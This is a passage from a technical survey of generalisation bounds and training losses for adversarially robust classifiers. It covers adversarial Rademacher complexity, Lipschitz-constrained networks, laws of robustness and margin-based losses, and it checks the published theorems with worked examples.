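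With K classes, the pairwise class margin over competitor j falls by exactly $\varepsilon\|w_y-w_j\|_1$ in the worst case, and Yin and colleagues use this expression. Khim and Loh shift each logit separately, which ignores anything the weight rows $w_y$ and $w_j$ have in common. Yet the extra term in their bound grows in proportion to K, compared with K√K for Yin and colleagues.

### Networks: a lower bound and two substitutes

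The √d factor carries over to networks. Consider all ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r. Yin and colleagues prove that their adversarial complexity is at least

$$c\,r\left(\frac{\|X\|}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\right)$$

for some constant c > 0, with ‖X‖ as in the spectral margin bound. The proof needs only linear functions. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the class contains every function w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ r/2, and a larger class cannot have a smaller complexity. By contrast, the ordinary bound of Bartlett and colleagues depends on the width explicitly only through a logarithm. The lower bound concerns the whole class, so it does not prove that the network training finds will generalise badly.

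An upper bound was harder to get, and both papers replaced the adversarial loss with something larger but easier to analyse. Khim and Loh let the adversary choose a different input change for every path through the network. They call this the tree transform, because separating the paths turns the network into a tree. Suppose two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always 0. At x = 1 with ε = 0.1, the tree transform uses 0.9 in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second, which gives −0.2.

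The result equals the lower limit from interval bound propagation when the network has one output and the attack changes each entry by up to ε. In both methods, the sign of the weights along a path determines whether the first-layer neuron takes its highest or lowest value. Khim and Loh's theorem is therefore a generalisation bound for the loss that interval-based training minimises. For a network with D hidden layers and largest row sums $R_k$, the attack adds

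$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(\sqrt{2D\ln2}+1)}{\sqrt n}\prod_kR_k$$

to the complexity bound, with no explicit factor of d.

Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, for networks with one hidden layer. Their extra term is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights, which is again a reason to limit the L1 norm of those weights.

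These theorems give valid upper bounds on robust error, but they compare it with the surrogate loss on the training set, which can be large even when the network withstands every real attack on its training data. They therefore cannot explain a jump from 4% robust error in training to 53% in testing.

### Why depth causes trouble

The worst input depends on the network. For example, two one-weight networks with w = 0.01 and w = −0.01 are nearly identical. But for an input of 1 with label +1 and ε = 0.1, their worst inputs are 0.9 and 1.1, at opposite ends of the allowed range.

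This undermines both proof methods from the previous section. Peeling removes the last layer, but the inputs that most damage the full network generally differ from those that most damage the smaller network that remains. Covering compares a network with its nearest match on the list, but the two now receive different inputs, and the values entering each layer also depend on the weights of later layers.

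Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, give what they describe as the first bound for the actual adversarial loss of deep networks. The bound relies on comparing two networks at the same input. Suppose network 1 has the higher worst-case loss and reaches it at the input $x_1$. Network 2's loss at $x_1$ cannot exceed its own worst-case loss, so the networks' losses differ at $x_1$ by at least as much as their worst-case losses do. Xiao and colleagues call $x_1$ an intermediate adversarial example.

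In the one-weight case, the worst-case scores are 0.009 and −0.011, a difference of 0.020. The second network has the lower worst-case score, so the shared input is 1.1, where the scores differ by 0.022. It is enough that the two networks have close scores at every input the adversary can reach, so there is no need for a formula for either network's worst input.

The covering argument then lists weight matrices, whereas the earlier proof listed a layer's outputs on the training data. The argument replaces a network's layers one at a time with the nearest matrices on the list. Each replacement changes the output by at most the product of the error in that matrix, the norms of the other layers, and the largest possible input length. This bound holds for any allowed input, so it no longer matters that the adversary chooses the input last.

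Such a list has to be very long, because its logarithm grows with the number of entries in the matrices. Let $N_w$ be the number of weights in the network, $B_k$ the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer k, and R the largest input length. If the adversary can move the input by a Euclidean distance of ε, the adversarial complexity of the ramp loss for L layers is at most

$$\frac{48}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,(R+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{N_w\ln(3L)}\,\prod_{k=1}^LB_k.$$

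When each entry can change by up to ε, the result has √d times the sum of ε and the largest absolute entry in place of R + ε. For two-layer networks, the result improves on an earlier one by Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of √ln n. It also has no separate factor for the number of classes, though more classes mean more weights in the last layer.

The bound is extremely weak as a guarantee. A margin can never exceed √2 R times the product of the norms, so no choice of γ can cancel the norms by more than that. The bound is therefore vacuous unless there are more than 4,600 training examples per weight. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, for one activation function and dataset, that depends on R + ε, the norms and n in the same way but does not include $N_w$. It is therefore an open question whether the upper bound has to depend on the number of weights.

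### Weight norms and the robust gap

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 8/255. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed range. The errors for the 19-layer version on CIFAR-10 were:

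| Training method | Test images | Training error | Test error | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Standard | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

(The second gap is zero only because the network failed on every attacked image, including those in the training set.)

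For each network they also multiplied the layers' Frobenius norms and divided the product by the fifth percentile of the margins over the training set. For the adversarially trained networks, they computed the margins on attacked images. The ratio was consistently higher after adversarial training, mostly because the norms were larger but also because the margins were smaller.

They use this to explain the table in two steps, attributing the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 points to larger norms and the rise from 26.34 to 58.90 to the attack itself. The first step is plausible, though it rests on a correlation. The second is much weaker, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, setting ε to zero in their bound lowers it by only about 3%. Their much larger attack factor comes from comparing their bound, which grows with width, with the ordinary bound of Golowich and colleagues, which does not. That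 difference is due to the proof methods, so it isn't evidence about the networks.

Weight decay narrowed the robust gap and reduced the norms. For the 16-layer network, the gap was smallest with a coefficient between about 0.003 and 0.007. But the fifth-percentile margin was negative at coefficients of 0.006 and above, so the network misclassified at least 5% of its attacked training images. At 0.009 the error was 90% on both training and test images, which is chance level for ten classes. Even the lowest combined norm under adversarial training, 6.0 trillion at a coefficient of 0.004, was about three times the 1.9 trillion from standard training. Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks with small norms cannot fit the attacked training data. They acknowledge that their bounds exceed a billion for these networks, so only the relative sizes could be informative.

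### Worst-case changes to the weights

Theorem 4 of Tsai and colleagues covers changes of up to ε to each weight in one layer N before the last. Like the tree transform, it avoids the exact worst case by using an upper limit. They start from their pairwise bound on the margin shift and simplify it until it holds for every competitor. With $R_k$ and $C_k$ for the largest row and column sums of layer k, the limit is

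$$\Psi(x)=2\varepsilon\|x\|_1\,\Pi,\qquad \Pi=\prod_{k<N}C_k\prod_{k>N}R_k.$$

The row sums come from the pairwise bound, and the column sums limit how large the activations entering layer N can be. The theorem then bounds the share of new examples that some allowed weight change would misclassify, where the change may differ from one example to the next. With $\Pi_{\max}$ for the largest value of Π in the class, the bound is

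$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\{M(f(x_i),y_i)\le\gamma+\Psi(x_i)\}+\frac1\gamma\left(A+\frac{2\varepsilon\,\Pi_{\max}}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|_1^2}\right)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here A is the complexity from the spectral margin bound, and it is present even without weight perturbation. The other term in the large brackets is the extra complexity from requiring robustness to that perturbation.

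The theorem's constants need checking. The standard bound contains twice the Rademacher complexity, and the proof bounds the complexity by the bracket divided by γ, so both terms in the bracket should be doubled. The printed theorem does not double them.

The omission is harmless for the robustness term. Ψ is never negative and, for a given network, is proportional to $\|x\|_1$, so, as with linear classifiers, it can help match the coin flips for only half of the outcomes. The proof ignores this, which makes its estimate twice as large as necessary and cancels the omitted factor of 2. No such saving applies to A. The theorem gives the main part of A a constant of 60 where the proof implies 120, although the sharper result of Bartlett and colleagues reduces this to 72.

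Tsai and colleagues also give a version for changes to several layers. The counterexample to their Theorem 2 does not affect this version, because its bound on activations uses column sums of absolute values, which do not account for the cancellation that caused the error.

### What the norm penalty guarantees

Since any layer might be the one that changes, both kinds of sum matter in most layers. Tsai and colleagues therefore add the penalty

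$$\mu\sum_{k=1}^L(R_k+C_k)$$

to the training loss. It restrains A as well, because a matrix's spectral norm is at most $\sqrt{R_kC_k}$. For the 2 × 2 matrix in the first section, this limit is √63, or about 7.9, and the spectral norm is 6.7.

One of their networks has four layers, with 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, ten classes and μ = 0.045. By the same argument as for weight penalties in the previous section, any solution that scores no worse than zero weights has norms that add up to at most ln(10)/0.045, or about 51. (The separate robustness term in their loss raises this to about 52 at most.)

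When a layer before the last changes, Π is a product of three norms. The product of three numbers that add up to 51 is largest when each is 17, so Π can be at most about 5,000. This upper bound comes from the penalty, not from a measurement, and the trained network's Π may be far below it. If all eight row and column sums were equal, each would be at most 6.4 and Π at most about 260.

The ceiling is too high to be useful. Suppose the pixel values of each image add up to 100, ε is 0.01 and the training set has 60,000 images. At Π = 5,000, Ψ is 10,000 and the robustness term is 41/γ. With γ = 1, that term alone is less than 1 only if Π is below about 120. Tsai and colleagues call their bound non-vacuous, but they base that claim on measurements of trained networks, not on this ceiling.

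The margin error is a greater obstacle than the robustness term. When all inputs have the same L1 norm, the robustness term equals Ψ/(γ√n), so setting γ to just a tenth of Ψ reduces it to 0.04. But a training example counts as an error unless its smallest margin exceeds γ + Ψ. Even with Π = 10, that margin must exceed 20.

Larger weights can help here. Doubling all four weight matrices leaves every prediction the same but multiplies the margins by 16 and Ψ by only 8, because Π excludes the changed layer's own norm. If γ grows in proportion to the margins, A/γ stays the same apart from a negligible remainder, the robustness term halves, and more examples may exceed the threshold. Theorem 4 therefore supports a norm penalty only when γ is fixed. Larger weights lose their advantage if ε grows in proportion to them, as in quantisation with a fixed number of bits, where doubling the range of the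 weights doubles the rounding error.

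## Theory of the trade-off between margin size and fitting the training data

In the bounds of the last two sections, the choice of γ has to balance the complexity term against the margin error on the training set.

### Choosing γ

Take the linear classifier from the section on weight norms, with B = 10, R = 1 and 10,000 training examples. Its complexity term is 0.2/γ. Suppose its margin error is 1% at γ = 0.25, 5% at γ = 1 and 30% at γ = 4. Leaving out the confidence term, the bounds on the error rate for new data are:

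| γ | Margin error | Complexity term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The middle value of γ gives the smallest bound, but we can't know this before seeing the training data, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ only for a γ fixed in advance. As with the norm limit B, we can solve this by dividing δ among the candidate values. With an equal split among three values, ln(2/δ) in the confidence term becomes ln(6/δ), which raises the term from 0.041 to 0.046 at δ = 0.05.

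A longer list of values increases the bound only slightly, because the confidence term depends on the logarithm of the list's length. Covering the range from 0.01 to 100 with powers of 1.1 takes 98 values and raises the confidence term to 0.061. For a γ between two listed values, one uses the lower value. This cannot increase the margin error, because any example that falls below the lower value also falls below γ, and it increases the complexity term by at most 10%.

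### Two training points that are close together

γ is chosen with the margins taken as given, but training can change them. If the network's Lipschitz constant is fixed, training can't enlarge the margins simply by rescaling the network, so enlarging them conflicts with fitting the training data.

Let u be a training example of class y and v a training example of class j, at a distance r from each other. The gap between the logits of y and j is at least M(u) at u, where M is the smallest margin. At v, where j is the correct class, the same gap is at most −M(v). Between the two points it can change by at most $L_{yj}\,r$, so

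$$M(u)+M(v)\le L_{yj}\,r\le\sqrt2\,L\,r.$$

The smaller of the two margins is therefore at most $L_{yj}\,r/2$, and the two certified radii add up to at most r. If the same image appears twice with different labels, r is 0 and at least one copy has a margin of zero or less.

The limit holds for negative margins too, which has a consequence for training. Suppose $L_{yj}$ = 1 and r = 0.5, so the margins add up to at most 0.5. The network can classify both examples correctly, or it can misclassify one to give the other a larger margin. The lowest total ramp loss for the pair is:

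| γ | Both correct | One misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

At γ = 1, the network does better by misclassifying one example, with margins of 1 and −0.5, than by classifying both correctly with margins of 0.25. Classifying both correctly becomes better when γ falls below 0.5, which equals $L_{yj}\,r$.

This gives a lower bound on the margin error of a whole training set. If 10,000 examples include 500 disjoint pairs in which the two examples have different labels and are less than $2\gamma/L_{yj}$ apart, the margin error is at least 5%.

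### What a fixed Lipschitz constant allows

Fixing a network's Lipschitz constant limits the size of its margins but not which predictions it can make. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that makes the same predictions.

They also prove that a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can represent practically any boundary between two classes. With two classes, one can use a single score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. The margin is then yf(x), and |f(x)| is a certified radius. For a given boundary, the function that achieves this is the signed distance: the distance from x to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Its certified radius equals the true input distance everywhere. (Brau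 and colleagues describe networks designed to have this property, known as signed distance classifiers.)

Constraining a network's Lipschitz constant to 1 does not stop it from memorising noise. Béthune and colleagues assigned random labels to the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and trained such a network to 99.96% accuracy on them.

Why, then, do such networks have a reputation for low accuracy? Béthune and colleagues blame the loss. With a temperature τ, the cross-entropy for two classes is

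$$\ln\big(1+e^{-\tau\,y f(x)}\big).$$

Most software sets the temperature τ to 1. Multiplying the score by τ has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ, so a network can make up for a low temperature by growing its weights, unless its Lipschitz constant is fixed.

A small example shows how the temperature τ affects the trade-off. Nine positive training examples lie at one point, and a single negative example lies at a distance of 1. The score can fall by at most 1 between them. At τ = 1, the loss is lowest when the positive examples score 2.34 and the negative example scores 1.34, so the network misclassifies the negative example but gives the other nine a larger margin. At τ = 10, the best scores are 0.61 and −0.39, and both predictions are correct. The negative example is classified correctly once τ exceeds ln 17, or about 2.8. As τ grows further, the boundary approaches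 the midpoint between the two groups.

At very low temperatures, minimising the loss amounts to maximising the average of yf(x), which is the average certified radius with misclassified examples counted as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the classifier with the highest average can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the two classes do not overlap. As the temperature rises to very high values, the loss increasingly rewards training accuracy alone. A small convolutional network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the temperature, or the equivalent setting of another loss, was adjusted.

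Higher temperatures also required more training data to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. This fits the margin bound, because raising the temperature has much the same effect as lowering γ for a fixed Lipschitz constant.

Béthune and colleagues go further and say that such a network can be arbitrarily large without risking overfitting, provided the margin is chosen properly. Their argument uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. If a prediction counts only when |f(x)| is at least the margin m, the VC dimension is finite and does not depend on the network's size.

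Functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can label any set of points in every possible way with margin m if the points are at least 2m apart. A ball of radius R holds at least $(R/2m)^d$ such points, where d is the number of input entries, so the number of points can grow exponentially with d. For 784 pixels and R = 4m, it is at least $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. No training set is large enough for the theorem's guarantee against overfitting to apply.

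### A lower bound on the training loss

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that networks with a small Lipschitz constant have too little capacity to achieve large margins on most of their training data. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average ramp loss on the training set satisfies

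$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma\big(M(f(x_i),y_i)\big)\ \ge\ P_e-2\,\mathcal R_S(\ell_F)-3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $P_e$ is the network's error rate on new data. They conclude that a lower Rademacher complexity forces the training loss up.

The proof in the paper's appendix takes the standard upper bound on test error and moves two terms to the other side. The resulting inequality is valid, apart from the small difference between ln(1/δ) and ln(2/δ), but it contains no new information about margins. Rademacher complexity is never negative, so the right-hand side, which is the lower bound on the average ramp loss, can never exceed $P_e$. For a network with a test error of 5%, this lower bound is at most 5%.

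For the linear classifier above, the theorem's lower bound can be far below the actual ramp loss. No margin can exceed BR = 10, so at γ = 100 every example has a ramp loss of at least 0.9. If the test error is 5%, the theorem gives a lower bound of only 0.01. At γ = 1 it gives −0.19, which is uninformative because a ramp loss is never negative.

Treating $P_e$ as fixed is also a problem, because $P_e$ and the training loss belong to the same network, and a constraint that lowers the complexity generally changes $P_e$ as well. The theorem does limit overfitting, in that a network from a small class cannot have a training loss far below its test error.

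To connect the theorem with Lipschitz constants, Lai and colleagues bound the complexity by

$$\mathcal R_S(\ell_F)\le\frac L\gamma\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|.$$

The sum divided by n is just the average input length, so the bound does not shrink as the training set grows. For the linear classifier it gives 10/γ, compared with 0.1/γ from the calculation that uses the cancellation between random signs. With the weaker figure, the lower bound on the training loss is negative unless γ is above 400, forty times the largest possible margin. (The step also requires scores that are zero at the zero input, which bias terms can prevent.)

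However, a bound that fails to shrink only slightly overstates the complexity of the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant L. If the training points are far enough apart, this class can match every pattern of signs with margin γ, and its complexity is then as high as a ramp loss allows. Béthune and colleagues also showed, in an experiment with random labels, that Lipschitz-constrained networks can fit noise. A small Lipschitz constant therefore does not imply a low Rademacher complexity at realistic sample sizes. A low complexity has to come from limits on weight norms or on the number of parameters.

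The last step in the argument concerns certificate regularisation, which subtracts λ max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy and so rewards large margins. Lai and colleagues state that, with λ = 1/γ, this extra term equals the ramp loss minus 1. Three margins are enough to check this at γ = 2:

| Smallest margin | Ramp loss minus 1 | Certificate term |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −1 | −2.5 |

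The certificate term equals the ramp loss minus 1 for every margin up to γ, including negative ones, but the two differ for larger margins. The proof in the appendix avoids the problem by setting γ to the largest margin in the training set, a condition missing from the main text. But γ then depends on the data, so the theorem needs a correction like the one described above for choosing γ. If γ is fixed instead, the certificate term can be lower than the ramp loss minus 1, so a lower bound on the ramp loss does not carry over to the certificate term for large margins, where Lai and colleagues need it.

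Lai and colleagues' conclusion that margins in a Lipschitz network cannot grow without limit is still correct, but it does not require Rademacher complexity. It follows from the two-point argument, because a positive margin is at most √2 L times the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. They used their analysis to motivate the logit annealing loss, which gives less weight to examples that already have large margins. Whether that loss works has to be judged by experiment, separately from the theory.

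### How many parameters a smooth fit requires

A boundary that a network can represent may still require many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly. They studied regression, in which the model predicts a number.

Their main assumption about the inputs is isoperimetry. For some constant c, every function f with Lipschitz constant L must satisfy

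$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)\quad\text{for all }t\ge0.$$

This means that a smooth function of many variables is almost constant on most inputs. With d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, the function differs from its average by more than 0.2 on at most 3 inputs in 10 million. This holds for inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and for suitably scaled Gaussian inputs.

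The idea of the proof is simplest with random labels of +1 and −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot be close to both values on a large share of the inputs, so one of the two has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Roughly half the training examples need that value. The probability that a given function fits all n examples is therefore about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. Among N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters behaves like a list of N functions with ln N ≈ p, up to logarithms, because one can round the parameters to a fine grid. Unless p is at least about nd/L², a fit is very unlikely. Rearranged, this gives

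$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

For a dataset the size of MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, a model with 60,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 28. A constant of about 1 would require 47 million parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit. Their construction stores every training input with its label and places a smooth bump of radius 1 around each input. But random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart, so the model outputs zero for nearly every new input and does not generalize.

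"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in a discussion it labels highly speculative. If the images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, the law requires between 1 and 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. The same reasoning for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger photographs, suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters.

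Bubeck and Sellke's law assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the data satisfy isoperimetry. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies two-layer networks without the restriction on weights, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) studies data that do not satisfy isoperimetry.

### A law of robustness for classifiers

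For a classifier, rescaling makes the Lipschitz constant of the logits meaningless on its own. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with class stability, the average input distance over the data distribution:

$$S(f)=\mathbb E\big[\text{distance from }x\text{ to the nearest input that }f\text{ classifies differently}\big].$$

Class stability depends only on the network's decisions, whether or not they are correct. It therefore also applies to networks with no finite Lipschitz constant, such as transformers with standard self-attention.

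Consider a finite class F of two-class classifiers in which every member has a class stability above S. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the decision regions, and with ln|F| at least n, von Berg and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity, averaged over samples, is at most

$$K\max\left\{\frac1{\sqrt n},\ \frac1S\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln|F|}{nd}},\ 2e^{-dS^2/(8c)}\right\}$$

for some constant K. For a quantised network with 8 bits per weight, ln|F| is at most 5.5 times the number of weights, so it plays the role of the parameter count p.

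The proof writes each classifier as the sign of its signed distance to the boundary and replaces the jump from −1 to +1 with a ramp of slope 2/S. The result is a Lipschitz function, to which the argument of Bubeck and Sellke applies, and this gives the middle term. The replacement is wrong only for inputs within S/2 of the boundary. Isoperimetry makes such inputs rare, because the distance to the boundary is itself a smooth function and so stays close to its average. That gives the last term. (The proof assumes a connected input space but draws a straight line between two inputs, which requires a convex one. Without convexity the signed distance can change twice as fast, which affects only the constants.)

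The law of robustness follows. Suppose that even the best classifier in F has an error rate of at least ε on new data, for example because some labels are wrong. If n is large enough, then with high probability every classifier whose training error is at least ε below that best rate satisfies

$$S(f)<\max\left\{\frac{3K}\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}d\ln\frac{6K}\varepsilon}\right\},\qquad p=\ln|F|.$$

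In high dimensions, a classifier that fits noisy labels therefore needs p of order nd to keep its class stability from shrinking as d grows.

For infinite function classes, such as networks with real-valued weights, class stability is not enough. The scores w tanh(x) for a tiny positive w and a tiny negative w are nearly identical but give opposite labels. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average margin of the predicted class divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score. With two classes, this is the average certified radius, so it never exceeds the class stability. The required number of parameters is again of order nd, up to logarithmic factors.

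### What the laws leave open

K is unknown, so the law describes how stability scales but does not give a parameter count for a particular dataset. Even with K = 1, c = 1, d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.07 for a model with as many parameters as examples. This hardly restricts anything, because inputs with this scaling have a length of about 1.

Isoperimetry causes a deeper problem, because it limits class stability directly. In a convex input space, the signed distance to the boundary has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its standard deviation is at most 2√(c/d). If the classifier assigns the two classes equally often, the average signed distance must also be close to zero. Together these facts give

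$$S(f)\le3.7\sqrt{c/d},$$

or about 0.13 for d = 784 and c = 1. The limit in the law of robustness is never below 3.78√(c/d) when K is at least 1, as it is in the proof. Every classifier that divides the inputs evenly therefore satisfies the law automatically, however few parameters it has. A stability of 0.36 would already require a classifier that gives the same label to all but 3 inputs in 100 trillion.

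The law can be more informative for mixtures, in which each class forms its own concentrated cluster. A classifier can then be constant over most of each cluster and still give both labels, and it needs many parameters only to change its output in small regions around wrongly labelled training examples. Bubeck and Sellke prove their theorem for mixtures. Von Berg and colleagues mention in a footnote that their framework extends to mixtures but do not prove this.

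The laws also do not show that nd parameters are enough for training to find a stable classifier. Von Berg and colleagues cite work on regression by Bombari and colleagues, which proved that this number is enough for networks that stay close to their starting weights but found that it is not enough for a model whose hidden weights are random and fixed. Whether gradient descent favours stable classifiers is also an open question. Von Berg and colleagues found that stability rose with width in trained networks, but this correlation cannot settle either question.

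Both laws apply only to models that fit the noise in their training labels. A small, smooth model might classify everything correctly if the labels contain no noise. When they do, a model can stay stable by not fitting the wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

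## Training experiments with margin and weight-norm penalties

Adding a margin term to the training loss raises certified accuracy, but usually by only one or two percentage points. Larger networks and extra training images have raised it more. The evidence on robustness to changes in the weights is much less consistent and comes mostly from attacks on small networks.

These experiments report two kinds of figure. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of test examples that are both correct and robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because an attack can miss the worst change. As *LiST* (2026) puts it, the two bracket the true value, but the bracket can be wide. One of the networks that Lai and colleagues trained had a certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, yet it still classified 62.6% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of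 strong attacks. (On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 108/255 is a Euclidean distance of 0.42. The other common radius, 36/255, is 0.14.)

### How the losses treat small and large margins

If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, training cannot widen its margins just by rescaling the weights. Under ordinary cross-entropy, widening a margin reduces the loss by less as the margin grows. Three modified losses change this in different ways.

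The first is certificate regularisation from the previous section, which subtracts λ max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy, where M is the smallest margin. Lai and colleagues credit it to Singla and colleagues. The extra term is zero for a misclassified example, because M is negative. For a correctly classified example, each additional unit of margin lowers the loss by at least λ, however large the margin already is.

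The second loss subtracts an offset ξ from the correct logit and divides all the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. With $p_y$ for the resulting probability of the correct class, the loss is

$$-T\ln p_y,\qquad p=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{f(x)-\xi e_y}{T}\right),$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The correct class now comes out ahead only if its real margin exceeds ξ. Brau and colleagues give √2 Lε as a typical offset, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. By the √2 rule, a margin larger than this certifies the example at radius ε.

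If L is not fixed, it has to stay in the offset. Growing the weights then raises the target along with the margin. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained networks this way in 2018, which made their layer-by-layer bound much tighter. Prach and Lampert later added the temperature T, the inverse of the τ in the previous section. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher T improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images.

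Logit annealing, the loss of Lai and colleagues, keeps the offset and the temperature and adds a factor that fades as the example becomes safe:

$$-T(1-p_y)^\beta\ln p_y.$$

The simplest way to compare these losses is by how much each one falls per unit increase in the margin. The following values are for two classes, with λ = 0.5 and with the settings that Lai and colleagues used for most of their annealing experiments, ξ = 2, T = 0.75 and β = 5:

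| Margin | Cross-entropy | With certificate term | Offset and temperature | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.06 | less than 0.001 |

In a batch of three examples with margins of −1, 0.5 and 4, the third is already classified correctly by a wide margin. It accounts for about 2% of the total slope of the loss under cross-entropy and 3% with the offset and temperature, but 24% with the certificate term. Under annealing its share is practically zero, so almost all of the update comes from the other two.

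Lai and colleagues also object that the slope of the certificate term becomes infinite as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. This is true if one plots the loss against that probability, as they do. But training works through the logits, and the slope with respect to the margin is only λ. Their practical complaint still holds, because the certificate term keeps rewarding larger margins on examples whose margins are already large enough. The term also switches on abruptly at a margin of zero.

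An offset of 2 is much larger than the tested radii require. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, it corresponds to a radius of 1.41, while certification at a radius of 108/255 requires a margin of only 0.6. At that margin, the annealing loss still has a slope of about 1.1. The slope decreases mostly between margins of 1 and 2. With more classes, it decreases at larger margins because the additional classes lower $p_y$ at the same margin.

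### What annealing gained

On CIFAR-100, Lai and colleagues compared the certified radii that three losses produced:

| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| With certificate term | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

The pattern fits the slopes above. The certificate term raised the median radius but also spread the radii out, with a longer tail of images with very large radii. Annealing raised the median further with less spread.

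These medians must cover only correctly classified images, because fewer than half of the test images in each of the paper's CIFAR-100 experiments had a certified radius of at least 0.14, so a median over the whole test set would be below that. A loss can therefore raise the median by making the network misclassify images that it would otherwise have barely got right. This may explain part of the gain from the certificate term, since Lai and colleagues observed that the term tends to trade clean accuracy for margin. It does not explain the gain from annealing, which left clean accuracy slightly higher.

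Measuring certified accuracy over the whole test set avoids the problem. The comparisons below change only the loss. BRONet and LiResNet are large convolutional networks with controlled Lipschitz constants, and LipConvNet is a much smaller one. Each cell shows the percentage without annealing, then with it.

| Dataset and network | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
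| ImageNet, LiResNet | 47.3 → 47.8 | 35.3 → 36.6 | 16.9 → 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, LipConvNet | 48.5 → 48.6 | 34.1 → 35.4 | 14.4 → 16.1 |
| CIFAR-10, LipConvNet | 77.5 → 76.9 | 62.1 → 63.4 | 29.2 → 32.6 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, large | 81.0 → 81.6 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, medium | 80.5 → 81.2 | 68.9 → 69.7 | 42.7 → 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, LiResNet with generated images | 87.0 → 86.7 | 78.1 → 78.1 | 53.1 → 54.2 |

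On ImageNet, the loss improved accuracy at every radius. On CIFAR-10, both versions of BRONet gained clean accuracy and lost certified accuracy at the largest radius, while the other two networks did the opposite. The large BRONet's half-point drop is only 50 of the 10,000 test images, but the medium version's two-point drop is harder to dismiss. LipConvNet's large gain may reflect a weak baseline, which used plain cross-entropy with no margin target.

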